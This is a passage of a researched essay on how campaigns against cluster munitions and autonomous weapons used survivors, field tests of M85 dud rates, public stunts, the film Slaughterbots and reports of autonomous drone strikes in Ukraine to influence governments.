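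An eyewitness reported that survivors moved people, but this is not evidence that any government changed its position as a result. The survivors may have had more effect on who attended. Thirty-seven governments came to Belgrade, 22 of them from affected countries, and two months later attendance in Vienna was double that in Lima. Many of the newcomers saw no reason to allow any cluster munitions. Nobody has separated the survivors' effect from that of other efforts. Norway had used the landmine treaty's tenth anniversary that September to recruit governments, Latin American states had met in Costa Rica, and campaigners had lobbied at a landmine meeting in Jordan.

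The campaign used pictures from Lebanon. One in the ICRC's *Cluster munition contamination factsheet* (2008) shows a man in an orchard looking up at a submunition hanging from a tree. At another site, the photographer John Rodsted filmed about 20 unexploded M85 submunitions on a patch of ground 50 metres square for Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines. UN peacekeepers had removed the visible ones before researchers arrived, so the researchers included the film in their data. King and colleagues calculated that if only 1 per cent of M85s failed, Israel would have had to hit that patch with 40 shells.

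Handicap International also confirmed 13,306 casualties worldwide, almost 98 per cent of them civilians. That share may be somewhat high, since armies don't always publish their own losses. But a sceptical diplomat could not dismiss 13,306 cases as easily as one photograph, and Borrie thinks the research drew in governments that had taken no interest before.

Public stunts are harder to connect with any decision. Campaigners' many public events around the Vienna conference attracted press coverage. Their best-known stunt, a "Ban Bus" that drove from Belgrade to Oslo, set off in autumn 2008, when the treaty text was already final, so it could at most have encouraged governments to sign.

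The clearest case of media affecting a government came from television in Norway, before the war in Lebanon. The Norwegian army owned 53,000 artillery shells full of bomblets, which it called "cargo ammunition" and insisted were not cluster munitions. Tormod Strand, a reporter for the public broadcaster NRK, became curious after meeting an Afghan woman whose arms a Soviet submunition had crippled. Strand and Grethe Østern of Norwegian People's Aid established that the shells were cluster munitions and that some contained M85s under another name. NRK broadcast the story in spring 2006, and Norwegian charities ridiculed the government. On 13 June the defence minister suspended use of the shells until the army had tested them again.

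Borrie interviewed Strand and defence officials, and has no doubt that the publicity pushed the government towards a leading role. The order of events supports this, as does the fact that the reports were about the same stockpile the minister then suspended. But NRK had exposed a contradiction in the policy of a sympathetic government, which is easier than persuading a hostile one. The coalition had already promised to work for a ban, and several of its ministers knew the issue well. The foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had previously run the Norwegian Red Cross.

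### The M85 tests

British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed that 0.74 per cent of their M85s would be duds. In 2004 Norway told the CCW that it would accept no more than 1 per cent duds from any cluster munition, in any weather and on any terrain. In 2005 the British army tested its M85s on a Norwegian range, and 2.3 per cent failed. Landmine Action, a British campaign group, obtained the test figure through a freedom of information request.

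In the new Norwegian trials in September 2006, gunners fired 192 shells onto flat gravel from 17 and 21 kilometres away, while sensors recorded the time and place of every explosion. Of 9,408 M85 bomblets, 104 failed, or 1.11 per cent. The failure rate was 0.92 per cent with the weaker propellant charge and 1.47 per cent with the stronger one, which made the shells spin faster and put more strain on the bomblets.

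The trial was less informative than it looks because the bomblets landed on gravel. Nearly all those that armed themselves exploded when they hit the hard surface, so only 35 self-destruct mechanisms had to work, and nine of them failed. On mud, snow or thick vegetation, many more bomblets would have depended on this backup, which failed about a quarter of the time in the trial, although 35 is too few to give a reliable rate.

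King and colleagues then measured the failure rate in Lebanon. King was a former British bomb-disposal officer, Dullum a scientist at Norway's defence research establishment (FFI), and Østern the campaigner who had worked with Strand. Israel had not released its firing records, so they had to work out how many shells had hit each place. Every shell drops a base section as it opens. Deminers searched the surface and the soil, counted the duds and these sections, and multiplied the number of shells by 49. Three sites gave firm results:

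- At one near Aytarun, they found at least 19 duds from at most four shells, or 9.6 per cent.
- At a neighbouring site, they found 17 duds from three shells, or 11.5 per cent.
- In a valley at Bafliyah, they found six duds from one shell, or 12.2 per cent.

They left out shells that had opened too low or hit the ground unopened. At Bafliyah this removed 43 duds from the count.

About 204 shells would carry 10,000 M85 bomblets. The table shows how many would fail at each rate.

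| Source of the rate | Failure rate | Duds per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| British assumption in Iraq, 2003 | 0.74% | 74 |
| Norway's limit, 2004 | 1% | 100 |
| Norwegian trials, 2006 | 1.11% | 111 |
| British trials, 2005 | 2.3% | 230 |
| Three sites in Lebanon | 9.6–12.2% | 960–1,220 |

A government that relied on the Norwegian trials would therefore expect about 110 duds, but the people living there might find around 1,000. Britain fired 102,802 M85s in Iraq. At the rate its commanders assumed, about 760 would have failed. Knut Furunes, a Norwegian bomb-disposal expert who worked there, remembered finding two to four duds per shell, which implies between 4,000 and 8,000. This estimate relies on one man's memory four years later, though staff from a Danish charity also remembered finding many duds.

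King and colleagues acknowledge that the Lebanese sample could not have included a strike in which every bomblet exploded, because clearance teams learned of a strike when someone found duds. They also got firm figures from at most eight shells. At another site, the Mines Advisory Group estimated a dud rate of only 1.5 to 3 per cent after a brief visit, though it expected a full search to find more duds. Ten per cent is therefore a poor guide to the average for the whole war. Chris Clark, who ran the UN clearance centre, told Inter Press Service that the average was at least 6 per cent.

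Even allowing for the bias, the 1 per cent claim is implausible. If each bomblet independently had a 1 per cent chance of failing, only about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds, as the shell at Bafliyah did. The neighbouring sites averaged about five duds per shell.

Some governments instead defended their weapons by counting only duds that had fully armed themselves, which they called "dangerous" or "hazardous". Germany proposed a CCW protocol on this basis in 2007. Only nine of the 104 duds in the Norwegian trials were armed, so this method would have given the M85 a dud rate of about 0.1 per cent. FFI's scientists expected unarmed duds to be safe to handle and tested this by putting 133 of them, of two types, into cement mixers for up to half an hour. Thirty-two exploded, according to *"Dangerous dud rate" is misleading*, a set of slides from Norwegian People's Aid.

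These tests were also demonstrations, but unlike a mock minefield, they could have embarrassed the people who staged them. If Østern's teams had found only one dud for every two shells, the army would have won the argument. Defence scientists had also helped design the tests, so other armies could not easily dismiss them as propaganda.

Dullum arrived in Lebanon in October 2006 believing the Norwegian figure and argued with Clark about it on the first day. Visiting the sites changed his mind. He told Borrie, "I had to admit that Chris was right." Dullum was a very good witness because he was an official expert conceding that his own trials had misled him. But he did not cause Norway's decision, since Støre had told parliament on 24 October that Norway would lead the way to a ban, and Dullum was still in the field when the ministers made their announcement. Borrie concludes that the findings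 confirmed what the government had already decided. They did make it harder for the armed forces to object. The army may also have had less to lose by then, since FFI (2007) judged that ordinary shells combined with newer target-seeking warheads would work better against armour than cluster munitions.

The effect on other governments was larger. Dullum presented early results to an ICRC meeting in Montreux in April 2007. When experts there asked a Swiss official why Switzerland trusted its own M85s, the official eventually answered that they were assembled in Switzerland. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who led the talks on definitions, said afterwards that the problem had become "a whole lot harder". The full study came out at the Vienna conference that December, and Borrie, who was there, thinks it may have had more immediate impact than any other study in the process.

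By then the organisers had changed the draft treaty to make exceptions harder to win. Three weeks before Vienna they circulated a text that banned all munitions with explosive submunitions, followed by three blank spaces for exceptions. Any government that wanted to keep a weapon now had to justify writing it into a blank. Campaigners had lobbied for this approach because they feared that separating good cluster munitions from bad ones would exempt the M85. The structure of the text was therefore not the study's doing, but the study deprived the M85's defenders of their best argument for an exception. Slovakia, Switzerland and Britain kept trying at the next conference, in Wellington, but the exception they wanted is not in the treaty. The treaty does include a minimum weight for submunitions, which was Dullum's idea.

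Norwegian People's Aid says in *NPA side event at the 13th Meeting of States Parties* that the study "played a key role" in the campaign. Borrie's interviews and the wording of the treaty support that claim. The charity republished the study after Lithuania gave notice in 2024 that it would leave the convention. *Notice of re-release* points out that even a 1 per cent failure rate would have left roughly 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon.

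### Why did Britain change sides?

Britain had used the M85 in Iraq and repeatedly defended it at conferences. Britain's position mattered to campaigners because other American allies might follow it. Two weeks before the Dublin conference ended, nobody outside the government knew whether Britain would give up its two remaining types, the M85 and the M73, a submunition that helicopters fire in rockets. On 28 May 2008, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up both.

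The technical evidence had been available for months by then. In January 2008, a few weeks after the Vienna conference, the defence secretary, Des Browne, was still telling campaigners at a Foreign Office breakfast that the army needed its M85s. The study may have weakened the ministry's case inside the government, but it did not persuade the ministry to drop that case. There is even less evidence that pictures persuaded the ministry. Borrie's account of the lobbying in Britain describes meetings, a poll and a letter from generals, but no film, photograph or survivor that influenced a minister.

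The campaigners learned at the breakfast that the government very much wanted to join the treaty. It claimed to be leading international efforts on cluster munitions, and Brown had promised in November 2007 to work for a ban on those that caused unacceptable harm. It was also working with many of the same charities towards a treaty on the arms trade. Charities such as Oxfam could therefore warn ministers that defending the M85 would damage the government's reputation on both issues.

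Margarita Petrova, a political scientist, explained Britain's change in a 2016 article, *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement*. Entrapment means that ministers who have publicly promised something find it politically damaging to be seen doing the opposite, and enticement means that they can also expect credit for taking the lead. In *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, Petrova (2019) compared the landmine and cluster-munition bans and again stressed the part praise can play. This fits Britain well, since campaigners told the government that walking out of Dublin would be a public relations disaster but also offered it a humanitarian success when it had few others.

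Pressure on the British government increased as the conference opened. On 19 May *The Times* printed a letter in which retired commanders, including Sir Michael Rose and Sir Rupert Smith, asked the government to give up its cluster munitions. Simon Conway of Landmine Action had come up with the idea, and Lord Ramsbotham, a former general, helped to find signatories. Like Schwarzkopf's letter on landmines, it made it harder for ministers to argue that the armed forces needed the weapon. Landmine Action and its partners had also commissioned a poll of nearly 2,000 adults, in which almost 80 per cent wanted Britain to support a ban, though this is an easy thing to say in a poll. Then on 22 May, Labour lost a parliamentary by-election in Crewe and Nantwich, where it was defending a majority of 7,000.

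Brown announced the decision six days later. The defeat may have made a weak prime minister eager for good news, or he may already have made up his mind and been waiting for the right moment in the negotiations. The dates fit either explanation. Britain also got something it wanted in Dublin, a clause that lets members of the treaty fight alongside allies that have not joined. Without it, Brown would have had to risk trouble with the United States as well as overrule the defence ministry.

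Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, the Irish ambassador who chaired the Dublin conference, told Borrie that public opinion had "a huge amount" to do with the result. Before the conference, he had found that politicians wanted to sign if they could, while diplomats were more cautious. He credited the campaigners with building up the pressure "without a Princess Diana," helped by Israel's use of the weapon in Lebanon.

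## How does the campaign portray weapons that few people have seen?

When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in 2013, it had no victims to bring to Geneva, no wreckage to photograph and no typical injury for surgeons to describe. The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions had all three. The new campaign used science fiction instead, which gave it a memorable name and a robot for photographers but also encouraged newspapers to treat the weapons as something out of *The Terminator*. In recent years it has turned to ordinary people's moral judgements and to reports from Ukraine and Gaza. The war reporting is much better evidence, although some of it concerns software that a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover.

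### From "science fiction" to "killer robots"

A few academics worried about autonomous weapons well before the campaign existed, but the established disarmament organisations did not take up the issue. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, warned about the weapons in the press in 2007 and helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. Another founder, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow, had published an article called "Killer Robots" in 2007.

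For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events over two years. She found that between 2007 and 2010 disarmament groups regarded autonomous weapons as science fiction and avoided the subject. Defence ministries listen to such groups only if officials think them serious and well informed, and a campaigner known for work on the failure rates of bomblets could have quickly lost that reputation by asking military officers about robots. The armed drones in the news had human pilots, and the autonomous weapons already in service, such as the Phalanx, shot at missiles and alarmed hardly anyone.

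*'Targeting Lethal Weapons'* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) lists more reasons why the issue looked unpromising. No government had offered to lead, as Canada had on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions. Some respected people, including the American roboticist Ronald Arkin and former ICRC president Jakob Kellenberger, thought that robots might spare civilians by making fewer mistakes than soldiers. Two other coalitions, one against nuclear weapons and one against the use of explosive weapons in populated areas, were already competing for the same people and money.

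In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report titled *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*. In Carpenter's account, the phrase "killer robots" risked making a respected organisation look silly, but it conveyed the report's subject at once. The Pentagon issued its own policy on the same weapons that month under the title "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", which is more accurate but much less likely to attract attention.

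In the phrase "killer robots", "killer" suggests murder rather than lawful combat, and "robot" suggests a machine with a will of its own. An officer who switches on a gun that shoots down incoming missiles would accept neither word as a description of it. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen doubt that anyone can reduce the case against autonomous weapons to a simple, catchy message. The slogan "Ban killer robots" is catchy, but it doesn't specify whether the ban should include that gun, a question governments have spent years on.

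Newspapers illustrated stories about autonomous weapons with pictures of the Terminator, and headlines in Carpenter's bibliography refer to similar films. In May 2013 *The Economist* ran "Terminator or Robocop?", and a year later, as the first Geneva talks opened, a *Wall Street Journal* blog ran "Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations". Campaigners also drew on science fiction. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the campaign, wrote "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" a week before those talks. In February 2014, when a remake of *RoboCop* reached cinemas, she wrote "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" for the campaign's website.

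It is less clear that the phrase made the campaign possible. Fear of looking like science fiction cannot fully explain the earlier silence. The link with science fiction was at least as strong in 2012, especially under this name, so something else must have changed. Carpenter argued in earlier work that a few powerful organisations, chiefly Human Rights Watch and the ICRC, decide which weapons the others campaign against. On that view, Human Rights Watch made the subject respectable by taking it up, whatever words it used. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen put more weight on careers. They describe a small group of professionals who move from one weapons campaign to the next, start a new one when they have spare time and money, and compete to be first on an issue.

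Both explanations fit the dates, since the cluster-munitions treaty was finished by 2008 and entered into force in 2010. Article 36, a small British organisation, offers a partial comparison because it had called for a ban earlier in 2012 under the drier heading "Ban Autonomous Armed Robots". But Human Rights Watch was so much larger and better known that any difference in the response would be weak evidence of the wording's effect.

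### A friendly robot in Westminster

The campaign introduced itself to the public on 23 April 2013, when a friendly, human-shaped robot walked across Parliament Square in London. The robot, named David Wreckham after the footballer David Beckham, handed out bumper stickers with the slogan #bankillerrobots.

The robot's friendliness was probably useful. The campaign wanted roboticists to join, and a cheerful robot that opposed killer robots showed that the campaign wasn't against robotics as such. The robot also gave photographers a picture on a day when the campaign had little else to show them. But pictures soon circulate without their explanation. The news agency AFP distributed a photograph of the robot with a caption calling it a mock "killer robot", so some readers will have mistaken the campaign's mascot for the kind of weapon it wanted to ban.

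Unlike the mock minefields in Vienna and Geneva, which showed roughly how a mine works, David Wreckham showed nothing about how an autonomous weapon matches sensor readings to a target profile. The robot's face and two legs also suggested that the weapon would look like a person, when the ones already in service looked like guns and missiles.

According to Carpenter, campaigners also argued over their logo. People recognise a humanoid robot immediately, but it looks like something from a film poster. A drone or a gun turret is closer to what armies buy, but viewers may assume that someone is operating it by remote control.

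Campaigners used humour with diplomats too. They handed out a spoof press release at the talks and found that their stickers started conversations. This helped in a small way, because campaigners have to approach strangers in corridors, and a delegate who would avoid a lecture on the laws of war may stop to ask about a sticker. Nobody has shown that such a conversation led a delegation to change its position.

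Activists used friendly robots at public events for years. In March 2019 they brought one to the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin, and in October they took the campaign's robot, David Wreckham, to the UN in New York while the General Assembly's disarmament committee was meeting. By then the Future of Life Institute, an ally of the campaign, had released the film *Slaughterbots*. Its swarms of tiny drones were much more frightening, but a friendly robot was easier to take to a government building.

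### What did science fiction do for the campaign?

Carpenter distinguishes three effects of science fiction. It has a disabling effect when it makes a real problem sound too silly to work on. It has an enabling effect when it gives people ideas and images for discussing a weapon they have never seen. Its social effect is on relations between people. Campaigners who know the same films can share jokes, which make it easier to approach a journalist or a diplomat.

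The evidence is best for the disabling effect, because the story does not flatter the campaigners who told it. But "it sounded like science fiction" may be partly a polite way of saying there was no money for it. Organisations turn down many proposals, and people asked about one years later tend to remember the most vivid reason.

The social effect is small, but Carpenter saw it firsthand at the events and did not have to rely on anyone's memory of how people talked there. She could not see the next stage, in which a diplomat goes back to the office and writes a report to the capital.

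If real, the enabling effect would matter most, but it is the hardest to establish. Carpenter was developing what political scientists call constitutive theories, in which stories shape how people first understand a thing rather than change their opinion of it. It is plausible that a delegate in 2014 understood "a weapon that selects its own targets" more quickly for having seen *The Terminator*. Testing this would require delegates who had never seen such films, and there were probably very few. Interviews with campaigners can't settle the matter either, because they chose the phrase. People put off by the name did not join the campaign, so a researcher at its events was unlikely to meet them. Survey experiments can at least test the wording on the general public.

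### *Immoral Code* and everyday machines

By 2022 the campaign had made *Immoral Code*, a 23-minute documentary that addresses autonomous weapons without relying on a robot. The film is about how people decide what is right. Human Rights Watch says it shows that people's decisions depend on moral codes shaped by their background, upbringing and beliefs, and that handing such decisions to a machine is wrong. Thompson Chengeta, an expert on international law who led the campaign's work in Africa, says in the film that machines can never "understand the value of human life" and that only people can make that judgement.

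Unlike warnings about malfunctions, Chengeta's objection would still apply to a weapon that never hit the wrong target. If Arkin is right that a machine could one day make fewer mistakes than a soldier, a campaign that talks only about mistakes would lose its case.

But a government can agree with Chengeta and still keep its autonomous weapons. It can argue that a commander makes the moral judgement when switching the weapon on, and that the machine only carries it out, as a missile does. The dispute is then about how much a person can responsibly decide in advance, for how large an area and for how long, and a film about ordinary people's consciences does little to settle that. The film's premise can also be used against the campaign. If moral decisions vary with a soldier's upbringing, some soldiers will decide badly, and supporters of autonomous weapons give this as a reason to prefer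 a machine.

The next large project focused less on the battlefield. Stop Killer Robots' *Exhibition launch* (2023) describes *Automated by Design*, an interactive exhibition that opened in New York on 13 October 2023, during the UN General Assembly. It was about "digital dehumanisation", the campaign's term for reducing people to data and then using the data to make decisions that harm them. Identity 2.0 created the exhibition with support from Amnesty International and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation. The accompanying film came from London, Nairobi, Rio de Janeiro, Tokyo and Nabi Saleh in the West Bank, and the organisers planned to take the exhibition elsewhere in 2024. They wanted politicians and the public to see autonomous weapons as relevant to their own families and communities.

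Comparing autonomous weapons to everyday computer errors was a sensible response to the lack of victims. Few people in 2023 had met anyone hurt by an autonomous weapon, but many had been misjudged by a computer. The weakness of the comparison is that the two problems have different solutions. An official who leaves the exhibition convinced that the police should not use facial recognition can consistently support a domestic law against it and oppose a weapons treaty. The connection is strongest for weapons that identify people as targets, and much weaker for those that attack ships or radars.

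The campaign continued to use imagined futures. Stop Killer Robots' *Call for Creative Submissions* (2024) invited young people to picture the world with or without killer robots for an art contest called Future 2045, with entries due by 1 December 2024. By then the campaign also had a more urgent story to tell, which doesn't fit easily with a contest about 2045 because such a distant date implies that there is plenty of time.

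### Ukraine and Gaza

In September 2025 the campaign pointed to wars already in progress. Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, a repost of an article from that month, mentions reports of weapons with worrying levels of autonomy in Ukraine and Gaza and calls the humanitarian harm "a reality". The Dutch peace organisation PAX, a member of the coalition, says in *Machines should not decide on life and death* that the consequences are visible in both places.

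The campaign relies heavily on these examples, but they involve different kinds of systems. Much of the reporting on Gaza concerns decision-support systems, which suggest targets for a person to approve. A sceptical delegate is likely to notice that the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes these systems, so a treaty limited to autonomous weapons could enter into force without affecting them.

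The Stop Killer Robots Youth Network (2026) told governments in June that AI decision-support systems had been linked to massive civilian casualties in Gaza, and added that human checks on them may be only nominal. People under time pressure tend to trust what a computer recommends, which is known as automation bias. If an officer approves every suggestion within seconds, the system may differ little in practice from an autonomous weapon. The network was speaking at a meeting on military AI in general, where decision support was on topic. The example is weaker in the CCW, unless governments there agree to define human control strictly enough to exclude approval without real review.

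A case from Ukraine is closer to what campaigners had warned about. Andrew Kramer of the *New York Times* reported in August 2026 that a small Russian drone, which looked like a model aeroplane, had hit a wall in Zaporizhzhia while heading for a petrol station. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old university student, and two other people. An experimental AI system, not a human pilot, was guiding the drone. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), which dates the attack to 6 July, adds that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Earlier drones had often used AI only in the last stage of a strike that people had planned.

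Campaigners no longer have to say that nobody has died, because they can now cite a name, a place and the remains of a drone. But they still lack what the ICRC's surgeons had for landmines, an injury that identifies the weapon. Shrapnel from this drone would have caused the same wounds if a pilot had flown it into the wall, so rescuers at the petrol station could not have told the difference. The difference became known because Ukrainian officials examined the electronics, found an Nvidia computer and told reporters what it had been doing. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in publicising such a finding. That doesn't make it wrong, but Russia can dispute an account of how software behaved much more easily than it could dispute a landmine injury.

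### The 2026 meetings

At the year's meetings in Geneva, the campaign put much of its effort into briefings. On 4 March it held a lunchtime panel at the UN's Palais des Nations with officials from Austria, Pakistan and Brazil, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Inflection Point at the CCW* (2026). Its delegation that week included young campaigners such as Lauren Barnard, who wrote about the experience in *Talking to the Future* (2026). The campaign booked another lunchtime session in the same building for 2 September, during the experts' last meeting. In a paper prepared for the autumn, Stop Killer Robots (2026) told delegates that more than 70 governments were ready to negotiate on the basis of the existing draft, a figure that may persuade diplomats worried about being isolated more than a picture of a robot would.

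Campaigners presented autonomous weapons to the public as a present danger. In October, the petition group WeMove Europe asked Spanish speakers to sign an appeal to EU leaders, *Pongamos límites a los robots asesinos* (2026). It described machines that decide who lives and who dies, and children killed in wars run by AI, and said this was "not a futuristic dystopia". The organisers hoped to take 100,000 signatures to the November conference. A few days before the conference opened, an Amnesty International director said that autonomous weapons were "no longer a hypothetical future threat", according to Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026). On 17 November, the second day of the conference, Stop Killer Robots protested outside the UN in Geneva to demand negotiations, according to ABC Color's *Activistas protestan ante la ONU para pedir un tratado* (2026).

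Campaigners still use the phrase "killer robots", though some now distance themselves slightly from it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) uses it in the headline, but the first sentence refers to autonomous weapons systems, "colloquially known as killer robots". Journalists still use the phrase too, but no longer pair it with the same kind of picture. The Next Web illustrated its report on the conference's outcome, Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026), with the flags at the Palais des Nations. For Travers's *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (2026), the website JusticeInfo chose a stock image labelled "killer robots army", of a kind newspapers might have used in 2013. NPR illustrated Foulkes's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) with a photograph of an armed robot that Turkish companies had demonstrated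 in April.

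## What does the film Slaughterbots claim, and does its scenario hold up?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released *Slaughterbots* in November 2017. The film lasts just under eight minutes and shows swarms of tiny drones hunting down politicians and students. Parts of the scenario have since come true in Ukraine, where drones have reportedly chosen their own targets and killed people. But they flew in groups of about ten or fewer, and apparently none was looking for a particular face. Defences also stop far more drones than the film suggests. The film's main warning, that a few people could one day launch a massacre with thousands of such weapons, is still plausible, though nobody has done it.

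### Why Russell wanted a film

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, became involved in 2013, when Human Rights Watch asked for support for its new campaign. Its letter warned that robots might shoot children playing with toy guns. Russell (2022), in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, calls the emphasis on such accidents a strategic mistake. American and British diplomats could reply that better software would protect civilians, and the argument distracted from what Russell saw as the real danger, the number of weapons.

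An army can't attack with many more remote-controlled drones than it has pilots. Autonomous weapons remove that limit. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) compares them with Kalashnikov rifles. A million rifles can kill a great many people, but only if a million soldiers carry them, and those soldiers need something like a whole country to support them. A million autonomous weapons would need only a few people to buy and program them. Russell made this case to the CCW in 2015, hoping to appeal to the great powers' self-interest, since cheap weapons of mass destruction would mostly help their enemies.

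At a meeting at West Point in 2016, a senior American defence official misunderstood the argument, telling Russell that experts saw no risk of accidentally creating Skynet, the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Russell says the official was "deadly serious". Russell had recently watched *Uncanny Valley*, a short film about video-game addiction, and decided there should be a similar film about autonomous weapons.

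Russell wanted a realistic image to replace the Terminator, which makes autonomous weapons look like science fiction. In his view, the Terminator also misleads people into thinking the danger is a machine becoming conscious and turning on its makers. The drones in *Slaughterbots* have no feelings and do exactly what their owners want.

Russell described the production to Crowder (2017) in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He wrote a one-page outline, the production company, Space Digital in Manchester, rewrote almost all of it, and FLI provided the money. The title was one of ten or fifteen candidates and probably came from the production team. The makers had been calling the weapons "drones", but the US government strongly objected to that word because it did not want a treaty on autonomous weapons to affect its remotely piloted aircraft.

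### What happens in the film

In *Slaughterbots*, the chief executive of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, presents a new drone on stage. It fits in the palm of a hand, recognises faces, dodges attempts to catch it and carries a small explosive charge. The drone flies at a mannequin and blows a hole in its skull. The executive says that nuclear weapons are obsolete and that a $25 million order of these drones could kill half a city.

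The film then shows news reports of unknown attackers using the drones to kill members of the US Congress and, later, hundreds of students at the University of Edinburgh. Larger drones blast holes in walls to let the small ones in. The filmmakers added every drone by computer, including the one in the executive's hand, but many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the sales presentation was real. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided* calls the film part of a "shock campaign" and says the fake company also had a website.

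At the end, Russell appears and says that the film shows "the results of integrating and miniaturizing technologies that we already have". He adds that letting machines choose to kill people would be devastating to security and freedom, and that time to prevent it is running out. Common Dreams reports that Russell and FLI screened the film in Geneva at an event hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts was holding its first meeting there that week.

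Reported view counts for the film vary widely. It had passed two million views on YouTube by late December 2017, about six weeks after its release. Its makers have since given much larger totals. In *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021), FLI gave a figure of over 70 million, and Russell later put it at about 75 million "on the web". These totals cover several years and apparently every platform that carried the film.

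Russell says that stills from the film gradually began to replace pictures of the Terminator in news stories, but he gives no count. The change was incomplete at best. When Fortson later asked for an interview, Russell agreed only if no Terminator appeared with the article. The film's title may not have helped, since FLI now acknowledges on its website, *Slaughterbots are here*, that words like "slaughterbots" remind people of *The Terminator*.

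### Scharre's objections

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote the best-known criticism of the film. Scharre had led the working group behind the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), Scharre called the film excellent propaganda but a miserable failure as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions that Scharre found in it:

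- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- Nothing can effectively defend against such drones.
- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". In January, Russell and FLI's Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied with *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2018). Scharre answered in February with *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), which said the two sides agreed on what engineers could build. They disagreed about what governments, armies and terrorists would do with it, and Scharre thought this depended as much on politics and institutions as on technology.

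### Can a tiny drone find and kill a chosen person?

The drone in the film carries three grams of explosive in a shaped charge, which concentrates the blast in one direction. In April 2018, the Swiss government's drone and robotics centre tested a charge of that weight on a model of a head and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive.

It is harder to build a drone of that size that flies well. By 2017, a US research programme had a flying machine weighing less than 30 grams, but its own turbulence disturbed it near walls, which would be a serious problem in a lecture hall. The drones that armies use are much larger. Turkey's Kargu-2 is about the size of a dinner plate and carries three pounds of explosives, roughly 450 times as much as the drone in the film, so it doesn't have to reach a person's forehead to kill them. In an essay on AI and war, Choussat (2026) attributes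 80 per cent of the casualties in Ukraine to drones, including ones that cost about $500. The film was right that small, cheap drones would be deadly, though people have piloted nearly all of the drones used in Ukraine.

Russell told Crowder that recognising the victim was not a great obstacle. He said a team could take a few months to build a quadcopter that would enter a building, find someone by their face and hand them a rose. A wartime crash programme might develop a mass-produced weapon in less than two years. The weapon could be less reliable than a self-driving car, because an attacker could send several drones even if each worked only half the time. Russia's ambassador in Geneva told Russell that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

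That forecast was much too long. The Russian drone that killed three people when it hit a wall in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 struck less than nine years later. Ukrainian experts think an operator programmed it to fly to a petrol station, and that it could use stored images of the terrain to stay on course (Meduza, 2026, summarising the *New York Times* investigation). They think that as it got close, its software searched the camera's view for objects it had learned to recognise, such as propane tanks, and picked one to attack.

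The evidence for this is fairly good. The drone had no antenna to communicate with an operator, and none of the half-dozen or so drones in its group was transmitting. The computer inside it was not encrypted, so the experts could examine its images and code. Ukraine had also found similar wreckage before the attack. The reporters did not publish pictures of the drone that killed the three people, but they saw two others and photographed the computers inside.

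But this weapon is cruder than the one in the film, because it looked for a type of object rather than a person. According to *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026), it was heading for the tanks when it crashed, so it killed people its software had not selected. An attacker may be satisfied with a weapon that works half the time, but drones that miss their targets still explode and can kill other people.

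An earlier Ukrainian test was reportedly even cruder. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that ten drones near Chasiv Yar cut their communications in mid-2024, searched for targets with their own software and killed Russian soldiers. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, who made it in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," which is nearly the opposite of how the drones in *Slaughterbots* pick one student out of a crowd. His account warrants caution because the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, and he sells drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomy.

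Ordinary weather also interferes with cameras. DroneXL (2026) reports that patchy snow against a mountain background seriously degraded automated flight in Swiss trials at Hinterrhein. A drone that navigates poorly over snow would probably also have difficulty identifying a face under a hat.

### Could anyone launch thousands at once?

Scharre doubted that governments would mass-produce tiny drones for killing crowds. Russell and colleagues replied that manufacturers were already mass-producing the Switchblade, an American anti-personnel drone with a wingspan of 0.6 metres, and offering a launcher that held several. The Switchblade still needed a radio link, but the Pentagon was working on drones that could hunt in groups with little or no radio contact. In 2016 three American fighter jets had released 103 small Perdix drones that coordinated their own flight. Perdix was unarmed, but Russell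 and colleagues couldn't see why anyone would want so many drones in close formation just for reconnaissance. Their argument is only suggestive, since large groups could also serve as decoys.

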